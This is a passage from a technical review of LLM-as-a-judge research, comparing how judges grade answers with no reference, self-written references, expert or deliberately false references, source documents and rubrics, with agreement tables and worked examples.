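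All the models except Gemma, which didn't keep to the output format, then served as judges. Four of these five judges are open-weight. Each judge could reason before giving a verdict, and its final verdict was the majority of five runs. Krumdick and colleagues split each judge's results by whether people had marked the judge's own answer to the question as correct.

### When the judge can't answer the question

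The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human labels in pairwise judging.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Expert's | Answered incorrectly: no reference | Own | Expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
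| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When one of two answers is right, chance agreement is about one half, so a kappa of 0.30 means GPT-4o chose correctly on roughly 65% of pairs. That share falls to about 58% when GPT-4o is given its own reference and rises to about 92% when it is given the expert's. On questions Phi-4 itself answered incorrectly, it does no better than guessing, with or without its own reference, but it chooses correctly on about 88% of pairs with the expert's.

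A judge's own reference helps all five judges on questions they can answer. On questions they get wrong, it lowers kappa for four of them and leaves Phi-4's unchanged. Each drop is within the margin of error, so the evidence that a wrong self-generated reference does harm is modest and rests on four of the five judges getting worse. Single grading doesn't show this pattern. On questions they had answered wrongly, Llama and Qwen agreed with people slightly more when they had their own references, and the other three agreed slightly less.

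The prompt's instructions to treat the reference as always correct and to begin by comparing the response with it may partly explain the harm. They apparently apply even when the judge wrote the reference. Without a reference, a judge might follow an unexpected but sound solution and accept it, but having its own wrong answer marked as correct gives it a reason to reject that solution.

An expert's reference removes most of the gap between questions the judge answers correctly and those it gets wrong. For GPT-4o, the gap shrinks from 0.48 to 0.09. Because the questions and responses stay the same, the gap comes mainly from the judge not having the correct answer, rather than from the questions being harder in general and their responses possibly being harder for any judge to grade.

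The gap probably looks somewhat larger than it should, partly because all five judges had also written responses, and the researchers found that judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than other models'. Whatever it knows, a judge that favors its own work will be right more often on questions it answered correctly and wrong more often on the rest.

The annotators also saw the expert's reference and were told to grade as if it were right, so a judge given that reference shares with them any debatable choice in it. One BFF-Bench question asks for the loan-to-value ratio of the first class of a set of securities, worth $183.16 million, against property worth $550.75 million. The reference first subtracts $20.35 million, a share of the loan that the sponsor has to keep, from the property's value and gets 34.5%. A judge without the reference could reasonably divide by the full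 value and get 33.3%, although the question does say to keep the sponsor's share in mind.

### How an overall average hides the split

In pairwise judging, GPT-4o's overall F1 score rises from 0.82 with no reference to 0.86 with its own reference answer. (For balanced pairs like these, F1 is close to accuracy.) Its own references help only on the questions it answered correctly, where F1 rises from 0.88 to 0.94. On the other questions, F1 falls from 0.62 to 0.54. The overall score still rises because GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

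A judge's average agreement with people also depends on the benchmark. If the judge can answer 95% of the questions, its failures on the rest barely affect the average. The same judge would look much worse on a harder set, and developers need harder sets to test strong models.

In single grading, overall agreement can even exceed agreement within both groups. When Qwen has its own references, its overall kappa is 0.43, but it is only 0.37 on questions it answered correctly and 0.21 on the others. An invented judge shows how this can happen. Suppose it accepts every response to an easy question and rejects every response to a hard one. There are 100 responses of each kind, and 80 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones are correct. The judge agrees with people on 160 of 200 verdicts, and since both accept half of all responses, chance agreement is 0.5:

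κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The judge always gives the same verdict within each group, so its kappa within each group is 0. Its verdicts distinguish hard questions from easy ones, but not right responses from wrong ones. It would be useless as a source of reward, because training compares responses to the same prompt.

### A small judge with an expert's reference

This table gives overall kappa in single grading.

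| Judge | No reference | Own reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Qwen 2.5 7B answered fewer than half of the finance questions correctly, against 68% for GPT-4o. But when grading single answers with expert references, Qwen agreed with people more (0.63) than GPT-4o did with no references (0.47) or with its own (0.52). In pairwise judging, Qwen's F1 with expert references was 0.85, while GPT-4o's was 0.82 with no references and 0.86 with its own. Krumdick and colleagues' claim that a weak judge with good references beats a strong judge with references it wrote itself holds for single grading but not for pairwise judging.

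Earlier work on short factual questions supports this. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly still judged responses to it accurately once they had the reference. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a similar effect with source documents instead of reference answers. They asked three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, whether claims agreed with a source. The best judge without the source scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775, where 0.5 is chance.

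Matching a response's wording to the reference isn't enough to judge whether it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues also used older automatic metrics to pick the response in each pair that shared more wording with the expert's reference. The best of these metrics, METEOR, reached a kappa of only 0.28, or about 64% correct. A wrong solution can differ from a right one by only a single figure.

### MT-Bench's faulty references

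The original MT-Bench paper introduced reference-guided judging in 2023. GPT-4 failed on 14 of 20 mathematics judgments with the default prompt, but on only 3 of 20 when it first wrote its own answer and then used that answer as the reference. The benchmark then supplied GPT-4's answers as references for all its mathematics and reasoning questions. But Inflection AI, a company that builds chatbots, pointed out in 2024 that many of these reference answers were wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of the 40 incorrect or inconsistent.

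One of the questions asks for the area of a triangle with vertices at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula is

Area = ½ · |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

The first term is 0 · (1 − 3) = 0, the second is −1 · (3 − 0) = −3, and the third is 3 · (0 − 1) = −3. They add up to −6, so the area is 3. The MT-Bench reference has +3 for the second term, so its terms cancel. It gives the area as 0, with the explanation that the points lie on a straight line. A judge that relies on this reference will reject a correct response and accept one with the same sign error.

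References with this many errors can still improve a judge on average, because most of them are right. In the newer study, GPT-4o's own references also improve judging overall, but they make it worse on the questions GPT-4o can't answer.

Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges deliberately wrong references. The judges rejected many more correct responses, though they rarely accepted incorrect ones. Reference answers to unrelated questions didn't have this effect, presumably because a judge can recognise that they are irrelevant. An almost correct reference can therefore be worse than an irrelevant one, or than none. GPT-4o sometimes identified a reference as wrong and overruled it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines such conflicts between a reference and the judge's own answer.

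An incomplete reference can also mislead a judge. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges marked 624 answers to factual questions against reference answers. They wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

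When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct, the judges did nearly as well as with human-written references. The researchers conclude that checking a model's answers is enough, which should take experts less work than writing references. However, GPT-4o answers only about 70% of the questions correctly. For the rest, where judges need a reference most, someone has to correct its answer, write a new one or find a model that can solve the problem.

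### Over-crediting without a reference

A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right could accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges tend to accept wrong answers. Working in three languages, they first tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared.

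Adding the reference flipped up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, though the typical rate was lower. A changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, but where people had also marked the answers, the new verdicts generally agreed with theirs. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend checking a judge on a sample with references before running it without them.

Presentation probably accounts for some of the leniency. Subramanian tested the small decision model Kev-4B on RM-Bench and found that its accuracy was 26 points lower when the wrong response was the more elaborate one. Judges that write out a verdict lost between 9 and 19 points. The loss disappeared when Kev-4B only had to decide whether the final answer matched a reference. Even with references, however, the 13 judges in *Judging the Judges* (2024) leaned toward accepting answers.

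Judges of computer code show the same tendency. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then judge whether the feedback was right. Most of the models almost always agreed with the feedback, correct or not, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the National University of Singapore. The paper proposes a statistical correction that uses a small amount of human-labeled data to estimate each judge's bias. With five labeled datasets, its estimates of how often a model's feedback was right were off by at most 1.2%. The correction helps measure how good a model is overall, but it doesn't identify which individual verdicts are wrong, and a reward model depends on individual verdicts.

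### Current judges and computed answers

Newer models could presumably answer many of the questions that the judges in *No Free Labels* missed. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, and two open models. Their 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, and a program computed the right answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Some questions require a figure from a single paper, others a median or a trend across hundreds. Qwen3-14B answered each question six times, looking up information in a different way each time, and got 20.4% of the 4,530 answers right.

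| Judge | κ with reference | κ without | Wrong answers accepted, with (%) | Without (%) | Correct answers rejected, with (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.557 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.087 | 10.3 | 45.7 | 16.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.112 | 17.0 | 58.0 | 7.3 | 22.4 |

The two Qwen judges heavily over-credit answers when they have no reference. Opus does not over-credit overall. It rejects a larger share of the correct answers than it accepts of the wrong ones. But it does over-credit answers that come from a database query. It accepted 46.6% of the wrong ones and put the system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%.

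Opus 5.5 did well on JudgeBench by reasoning through the problems, but it can't work out the median efficiency of hundreds of devices without seeing their measurements. On questions about comparisons and trends, its kappa was at most 0.09 without a reference and at least 0.90 with one. Giving it the passages the answering system had retrieved barely helped, since there were at most eight, too few to answer a question about the whole literature. Even on figures from a single paper, it accepted 35% of the wrong answers. A paper may report several devices, so a plausible number can belong to the wrong one.

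In the reference condition, the judges also received a rule for how close an answer had to be, for example within 5% for a median. That rule may account for some of the gain, though it can hardly explain much of a rise from 0.557 to 0.982.

Averages are misleading here too, because a judge's errors can cancel out. When Opus had the retrieved passages, it estimated overall accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly the true 20.4%, but it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepted about 14 of the 20 correct ones and 7 of the 80 wrong ones, for a total of 21. Opus still ranked the systems more or less correctly, but the Qwen judges did not. Without references, both Qwen judges ranked the system that answered from memory first, although it was right only 4.2% of the time.

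Judges of open-ended writing can also be too generous, though questions with computed answers are an extreme case. In *QUEST* (2026), a judge scores research reports against a rubric, and the scores are used as a training reward. The judge also scores a reference report separately to keep its scoring consistent. In an early trial without the reference report, about half of the responses scored close to the maximum of 1.

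### What carries over to trained evaluators

The five judges in *No Free Labels* and the three in the solar-cell study are general-purpose models, so neither study shows directly what Prometheus or Auto-J would do. The closest evidence comes from five reward models that Krumdick and colleagues ran on the *No Free Labels* pairs. These models, trained on human or model preferences to give each response a single number, had the highest RewardBench scores at the time. Without references, their kappas ranged from 0.24 to 0.44, so the best chose correctly on about 72% of pairs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which weren't trained as judges, each reached an F1 of 0.82 without references, so preference training evidently didn't make up for the missing answers.

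An evaluator that writes feedback might do better than a model that only outputs a number, but there is little reason to expect it to judge reliably without a reference on questions it can't answer itself. Prometheus 2 7B starts from Mistral 7B, which can probably answer fewer of these questions than the judges in the study, so without a reference it would be close to guessing on more of them. CritiqueLLM also did much worse without a reference, even though it was trained on prompts that lacked one.

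The results for judges using their own references matter more for newer evaluators such as J1 and RM-R1, which write an answer before they judge. Writing an answer first should help them on problems they can solve, but help little or even hurt on the others. The pairwise results also mildly support Xu and colleagues' decision not to have FARE write its own references.

Qwen's results are encouraging for evaluators that receive references, because a 7B model without special training made good use of an expert's answer. Training with references should improve that skill, as it did for Prometheus 2. The main doubt is that a trained evaluator may ignore the reference, as Hercule often did on mathematical questions.

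The missing test would be easy to run because Krumdick and colleagues have published their data. Someone could run Prometheus 2 on the 604 pairs with no reference, with one written by Mistral (its base model) and with the expert's, then separate the results by whether Mistral can answer the question. If Prometheus 2 stayed near chance without a reference on the questions Mistral gets wrong, its training would have taught it how to grade but left it dependent on a reference answer.

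## When the reference contradicts the judge or is one good answer among many

Expert references helped judges grade finance and mathematics answers, but people had checked those references, and most of the questions had a definite answer. A reference may help less when it contradicts what the judge model learned in training, or when it is only one of many good answers. Researchers tested both situations in 2026.

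### Swapping the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues tested whether 13 prompted judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families would still grade by a reference answer when it was false. They took about 3,450 factual questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a different one. GPT-4o wrote two responses to each question, one with the original answer and one with the replacement.

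One of the questions asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is the tiger Shere Khan, and the replacement is Bing Russell, an actor. Each question yields four pairings:

| Reference | Response | Verdict that follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
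| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the last column. Lee and colleagues calculate it separately for the two kinds of reference and take the difference:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0 between its scores with original and swapped references. A judge that ignores the reference and grades by the facts scores 100% with original references and 0% with swapped ones. A judge that rejects every response scores 50% with both, so a score near 50% doesn't necessarily mean the judge is guessing.

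Most of the replacements are random or plausible swaps. A random swap takes another answer of the same type from the same dataset, as with Bing Russell. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong but believable answer, such as that Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes".

### Judges that reject both answers

The table gives results in percent for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted each of the two responses when the reference was false. A judge that follows the reference would accept every response that repeats it and none that give the true answer.

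| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Gap | Accepted: repeats false reference | Accepted: true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 57.6 | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 13.8 | 94.4 | 25.4 |
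| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

(The thinking models write out long reasoning before they answer. For the 30B one, the paper's breakdown implies 84.5% with swapped references instead of 85.2%.)

Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4o score close to 50% because they reject nearly every response. They behave as if a response had to agree with both the reference and their own knowledge, which is impossible when the two conflict. The judges in Krumdick et al. were similarly strict when given deliberately wrong references. The 4B thinking model instead accepts most responses that agree with either the reference or its own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B comes closest to ignoring the reference.

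SciQ with random swaps is the hardest of the tests. Qwen-3-30B's gap is 19.1 points on SciQ with plausible swaps and 13.0 points on PopQA with random swaps. Most PopQA questions are "who" questions, so a random person is at least a possible answer, while a random scientific term often makes no sense as an answer to a SciQ question.

### When the false reference is the judge's own answer

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to a conflict between the reference and what the judge already knows. To test this, they asked each judge the questions directly. Where its answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. The gap on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, then almost vanished, so the judges can grade by a changed reference if they agree with it.

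But conflict can't be the whole explanation. In this control, the *original* reference contradicts the judge's answer. If any conflict led a judge to disregard the reference, accuracy would be clearly lower with the original references than with the swapped ones. The gap was close to zero, so the judges followed both kinds about equally well.

The judge's certainty is probably what matters. A judge is often unsure about the questions it answers wrongly and may recognize the right answer when it sees it, whereas few models are unsure about Shere Khan. Two other results fit this explanation. On FreshQA, which sorts questions by how quickly the facts change, the gap was small for fast-changing facts, where a model has less reason to be certain. The gap was also larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. When the replacement star of *The Elephant Man* was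 Dwayne Johnson, for example, the judge had presumably learned enough about him to be sure that he wasn't in the film.

### Do more capable judges follow the reference?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem. For example, Qwen-3-30B has a larger gap on NQ-Open than Qwen-3-4B (28.9 points against 23.7).

Their own results for reasoning models don't fit this conclusion. GPT-5, a strong reasoning model from August 2025, loses only 2.3 points on SciQ's random swaps and at most 2.8 points in any of the eight tests. Thinking cuts Qwen-3-30B's loss on SciQ from 49.3 points to 13.8, but it cuts the 4B model's loss only from 44 points to 40, so size does seem to matter among models that reason. The conclusion does hold for larger models that answer directly.

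Asking an ordinary model to reason doesn't have the same effect. When GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning before the verdict, its gap on SciQ fell from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible swaps but rose from 48.7 to 66.2 with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to judge only by the reference worked better but still left a gap of 34.1 points with random swaps.

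*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that a newer model can also have trouble setting its knowledge aside. Sun and colleagues told six models to answer multiple-choice questions only from a given passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, about 31 points, when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its knowledge. They suggest that stronger models may therefore be more biased as judges. But the only judge they tested was GPT-4o, and answering from a long passage is a different task from checking a response against a short reference, so GPT-5's results as a judge are better evidence on this point.

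### When a judge should overrule a reference

If a fact has changed since the judge was trained, such as who holds an office, the reference is right and the judge is out of date. The reference may also follow an organization's own conventions, which a general-purpose model could not have learned. The judge should defer to the reference in these cases but overrule it when it is mistaken, as 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references were.

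Every swapped reference in Lee and colleagues' experiment is false, so we can also score the verdicts against the true answers by subtracting each original score from 100. By this standard, Qwen-2.5-72B is right in 64.9% of its SciQ verdicts and GPT-5 in only 4.7%, because GPT-5 accepts nearly every response that repeats the false reference. If developers used GPT-5 to reward a model in training, it would pass almost every error in their references on to that model. Qwen-3-30B avoids this, but it rejects the true answer almost as often as the false one, so it would rarely reward the model for answering correctly.

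Sun and colleagues give an example in which a judge breaks its instructions for a good reason. The question is whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer is "Yes". A passage recommends motor oil, among other dangerous remedies, and the response repeats the advice. GPT-4o marked the response as incorrect, partly because the advice could cause harm. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure because the judge only had to check agreement with the reference, but a developer training a medical assistant would want that verdict. Across 50 examples of this kind, GPT-4o's kappa with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators.

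A developer could ask the judge for two verdicts, one on whether the response agrees with the reference and one on whether the reference looks wrong, and have a person review the conflicts. Lee and colleagues instead suggest fine-tuning judges on examples where the required verdict contradicts the judge's knowledge. This should make judges follow references more closely, including the wrong ones. None of the 13 judges was a trained evaluator, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with references has already had this effect on Prometheus.

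A judge can contradict the reference without either being wrong, because a question may have several good answers and the reference may give only one. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, on the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference was based on the assumption that the user wanted to know who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The response made clear that it took the question to be about the characters themselves, and the judge accepted it. The paper concedes that the response is hard to fault.

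### One right answer or many

Kumar and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Hosho, tested references with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They used one task with a single right answer per question and another with many acceptable outputs. In both tasks, they also tried giving the judge the source, which is the text the output should agree with.

The single-answer task uses 500 pairs of answers from HaluEval, each with one correct answer and one made-up answer. The source is a passage of supporting knowledge. The other task uses FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people marked the sentences with factual errors. The sample has 632 sentences, and about half contain errors. The source is the news article, and the reference is a human-written summary.

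The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of good items it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Judge receives | Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference and source | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

On questions, the judge does better with the reference than with the source, and adding the source to the reference doesn't help further. Most of the advantage comes from fewer false alarms, since the judge wrongly flags 4% of correct answers with the reference and 15% with the source. Kumar and colleagues point out that correct answers are easy to recognize with the reference because they simply repeat it. Made-up answers are a fairer comparison, and the judge catches 88% of them with the reference and only slightly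 fewer, 85%, with the source.

On news summaries, giving the judge only the reference works no better than giving it nothing to check against. Adding the reference to the article makes the judge worse. It wrongly flags 70% of correct sentences when it has both, up from 31% with the article alone. It does catch more of the real errors (93% instead of 84%), but only because it flags more sentences overall.

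The effect on precision, the share of flagged sentences that really contain an error, is also large. Precision is 0.544 with neither text, 0.739 with the article, and 0.579 with the article and the reference. The reference therefore removes most of what the article had gained:

(0.739 − 0.579) / (0.739 − 0.544) = 0.160 / 0.195 = 82%

### Why a difference from the reference may not be an error

A response that says the same thing as an acceptable reference answer is also acceptable. If the reference is the only acceptable answer, any difference in content is an error, but if the prompt has many acceptable answers, a difference from the reference is almost no evidence that the response is wrong.

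Suppose an article reports that a council will close a bridge for six weeks for repairs costing £2 million. A reference summary might mention only the six-week closure. A response that gives the cost is just as faithful to the article, but a judge that looks for the cost in the reference won't find it. Kumar and colleagues think this is why their judge flagged so many correct sentences. In the first Prometheus paper, both GPT-4 and Prometheus took a point off an answer about small shops partly because it left out something the reference included.

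References for news summaries can also contain facts that aren't in the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied XSum, where each reference is the opening sentence a BBC journalist wrote for the story. These sentences often include true information that the rest of the article leaves out. In an example from *FEQA* (2020), the article mentions only "Ms Wood", while the reference adds her first name, Leanne, and says that she leads the party Plaid Cymru. A judge that relies on such a reference may accept details that the summarizing model had no basis for. This would cause the judge to miss errors, whereas Kumar and colleagues' judge mainly raised false alarms.

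It is less clear why the judge relies on the reference when it also has the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for the relevant passage, but they didn't test this.

A similar problem can arise without a reference in the prompt. When Kumar and colleagues removed the question from the HaluEval prompt, the judge's balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, even though it had neither the reference nor the source. The share of correct answers it flagged fell from 54% to 20%. They suggest that when the judge had the question, it generated its own answer and used that as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

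### How strong the evidence is

The contrast between the two tasks is based on one dataset per task and a single judge model. Kumar and colleagues ran the reference conditions three times with almost identical results, which shows that the scores are stable for these articles and questions, but not that they would hold for others.

Besides the number of acceptable outputs, the tasks differ in how the judge responded and how its votes were counted. On HaluEval, the judge gave a verdict on a whole answer, and the majority of three votes counted. On FRANK, it listed defects in free text, and a second model decided which sentence each complaint referred to. A complaint counted if it appeared in any of the three votes. Counting every complaint raises false alarms in all four conditions, which helps explain why the judge flagged 80% of correct sentences even with no reference, but not why adding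 a reference when the judge already had the article more than doubled the false alarms.

A more direct test would give the judge several reference summaries of the same article. If the explanation is right, false alarms should fall as the references cover more of what a faithful summary might include. The paper doesn't report such a test.

Before running most of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions, many with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their criteria, and 50 went in the predicted direction. Both predictions about references for news summaries succeeded. The question-answering comparison was an exploratory test they added after writing the predictions. The predictions are in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm when the company wrote them. It did publish all the failures, which include most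 of the quantitative predictions from its own theory of what judges need.

### A reference can help in a choice between two summaries

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result on open-ended prompts. In its tests, 11 open models chose the better of two responses, with human preferences as the standard. GPT-4o wrote the references for all five test sets.

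| Test set | No reference (%) | With reference and guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | 83.4 | 86.8 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 67.8 | 74.9 |
| MT-Bench | 70.9 | 76.7 |
| InstruSum | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| HREF | 75.4 | 82.7 |

The reference helps on InstruSum, the closest to Kumar and colleagues' task. The task is to summarize an article to meet a particular request, so the judge has the article as well as the reference.

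One reason may be that the judge is choosing between two responses. Two good summaries will both differ from the reference, so a judge that penalizes every difference penalizes both, and the penalties partly cancel out. They don't cancel out when a judge checks a single response sentence by sentence. A reference may therefore be safer for ranking two responses than for finding errors in one. But Shi and colleagues also report gains when judges score responses separately, so this can't be the only reason.

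The judge's instructions also affect accuracy. The successful prompt includes instructions to check facts, especially numbers, against the reference and to see how the reference meets the request. Shi and colleagues also tested an older prompt that supplies the same GPT-4o references with little guidance. Its average accuracy over the five sets was 74.0%, compared with 79.1% for the successful prompt and 73.7% for their best prompt without a reference. On InstruSum, the older prompt improved by only half a point over its version without a reference.

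The guided prompt also tells judges to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. That rule would count against the bridge summary that gives the cost of repairs. On these test sets it evidently does more good than harm, perhaps because it discourages padding, but it could penalize a response that is better than the reference. Another prompt had judges choose the response more similar to the reference. It did slightly worse on every test set, with 72.9% on InstruSum and 77.7% on average.

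The references came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges. The weakest judge gained the most from them. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B's fell by about a point. With the older prompt, references that the judges wrote themselves lowered accuracy on InstruSum from 70.2% to 69.5%.

### Source documents instead of references

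When a response has to agree with a particular text, the judge can check it against that text directly. A news article supports every faithful summary of it, including those that select different facts, so a source doesn't favor one acceptable output over another. Nobody has to write the source for the evaluation, either. A system that retrieves passages before it answers could pass them to the judge.

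On FRANK, the article helped almost entirely by preventing false alarms. The judge flagged 31% of correct sentences with the article, down from 80% without it, but it also missed a few more real errors.

The judge may need only a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved passages, in which people had marked the errors. The judge found 92.7% of the errors when it had the full source, and 90.8% when it had only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. False alarms per error-free answer rose from 3.36 with the full source to 3.73 with the three sentences. They fell to 2.88 when the judge had the full source with numbered sentences and had to cite one for each error it reported.

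The source has to be the right one, however. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a passage that belonged to a different question. The judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. So a retrieval system that finds the wrong passage could make the judge worse than one that finds nothing.

Even the right source doesn't always help. On HaluEval's summaries of long documents, adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. In translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it had the English original, perhaps because it focused more on meaning and less on fluency. Retrieved passages barely helped in the solar-cell study.

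A judge can use a source to check whether a statement is supported, but not whether a summary is well written or focuses on what the reader needs. Many open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, have no source for the judge to check the response against.

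## How much a rubric adds to a judge's accuracy, and who can write it

People can write a rubric even for an open-ended request, such as one for a metaphor about time. How much the rubric helps depends on how much the judge would have worked out without it. The Prometheus papers provide little evidence about this for an already trained evaluator, because Prometheus retrained the model without a rubric and Prometheus 2 never removed the rubric. Most direct tests use models prompted to act as judges.

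### Four levels of instruction

An early test appears in Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. They used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria, such as fluency, empathy and logical correctness, and gave the judges no reference answers. They compared four ways of scoring a response:

1. Perplexity, which requires no judging prompt and measures only how likely the model finds the text.
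2. A generic prompt, which asks for a quality score from 1 to 5.
3. A prompt that names the criterion, such as "Logicality", without defining it.
4. A full rubric, which defines the criterion and describes each score.

For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ))

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gives each token after reading the task and the text so far. A low value means that the text resembles what the model itself would write. If a prompted judge agrees with people no better than this, it may be rewarding familiar text instead of following its instructions.

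The table gives average Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
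| Prometheus 2 | – | – | 0.266 | 0.333 |

For the six prompted judges, naming the criterion raises the average correlation from 0.304 to 0.341, and the full rubric raises it only to 0.358. The two smallest open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gain the most from the extra detail.

A detailed rubric helps with qualities that a judge wouldn't normally associate with good writing. On two collections of short stories, with criteria such as surprise and empathy, the full rubric raises the correlation by 0.056 and 0.067 over the criterion's name alone. It also adds 0.043 on step-by-step reasoning problems. On the other five datasets, the change is between −0.014 and 0.007. Perplexity does better than any prompt on fluency and readability, with a correlation of 0.731, compared with 0.341 for the full rubric.

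With a general rubric, the judge still has to work out whether a solution is right. On logical correctness, the correlation was 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. The weaker judges gave high scores to most wrong solutions.

Prometheus 2, the only trained evaluator in the study, has the lowest correlation of all the judges when given a full rubric. It normally receives a reference answer too, which may partly explain the low correlation. Murugadoss and colleagues omit its results with the two shorter prompts because those results were very poor, which suggests that it depends on its rubric more than the other judges do.

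### Removing the rubric, the reference or both

Those results are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced every judge in the table. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) reports a similar test with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on BiGGen Bench, where each prompt has its own rubric. The study also removed the reference answer, both alone and together with the rubric. Each judge scored each response five times, and the table gives the correlation between its average score and the human score.

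| Judge receives | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Rubric only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

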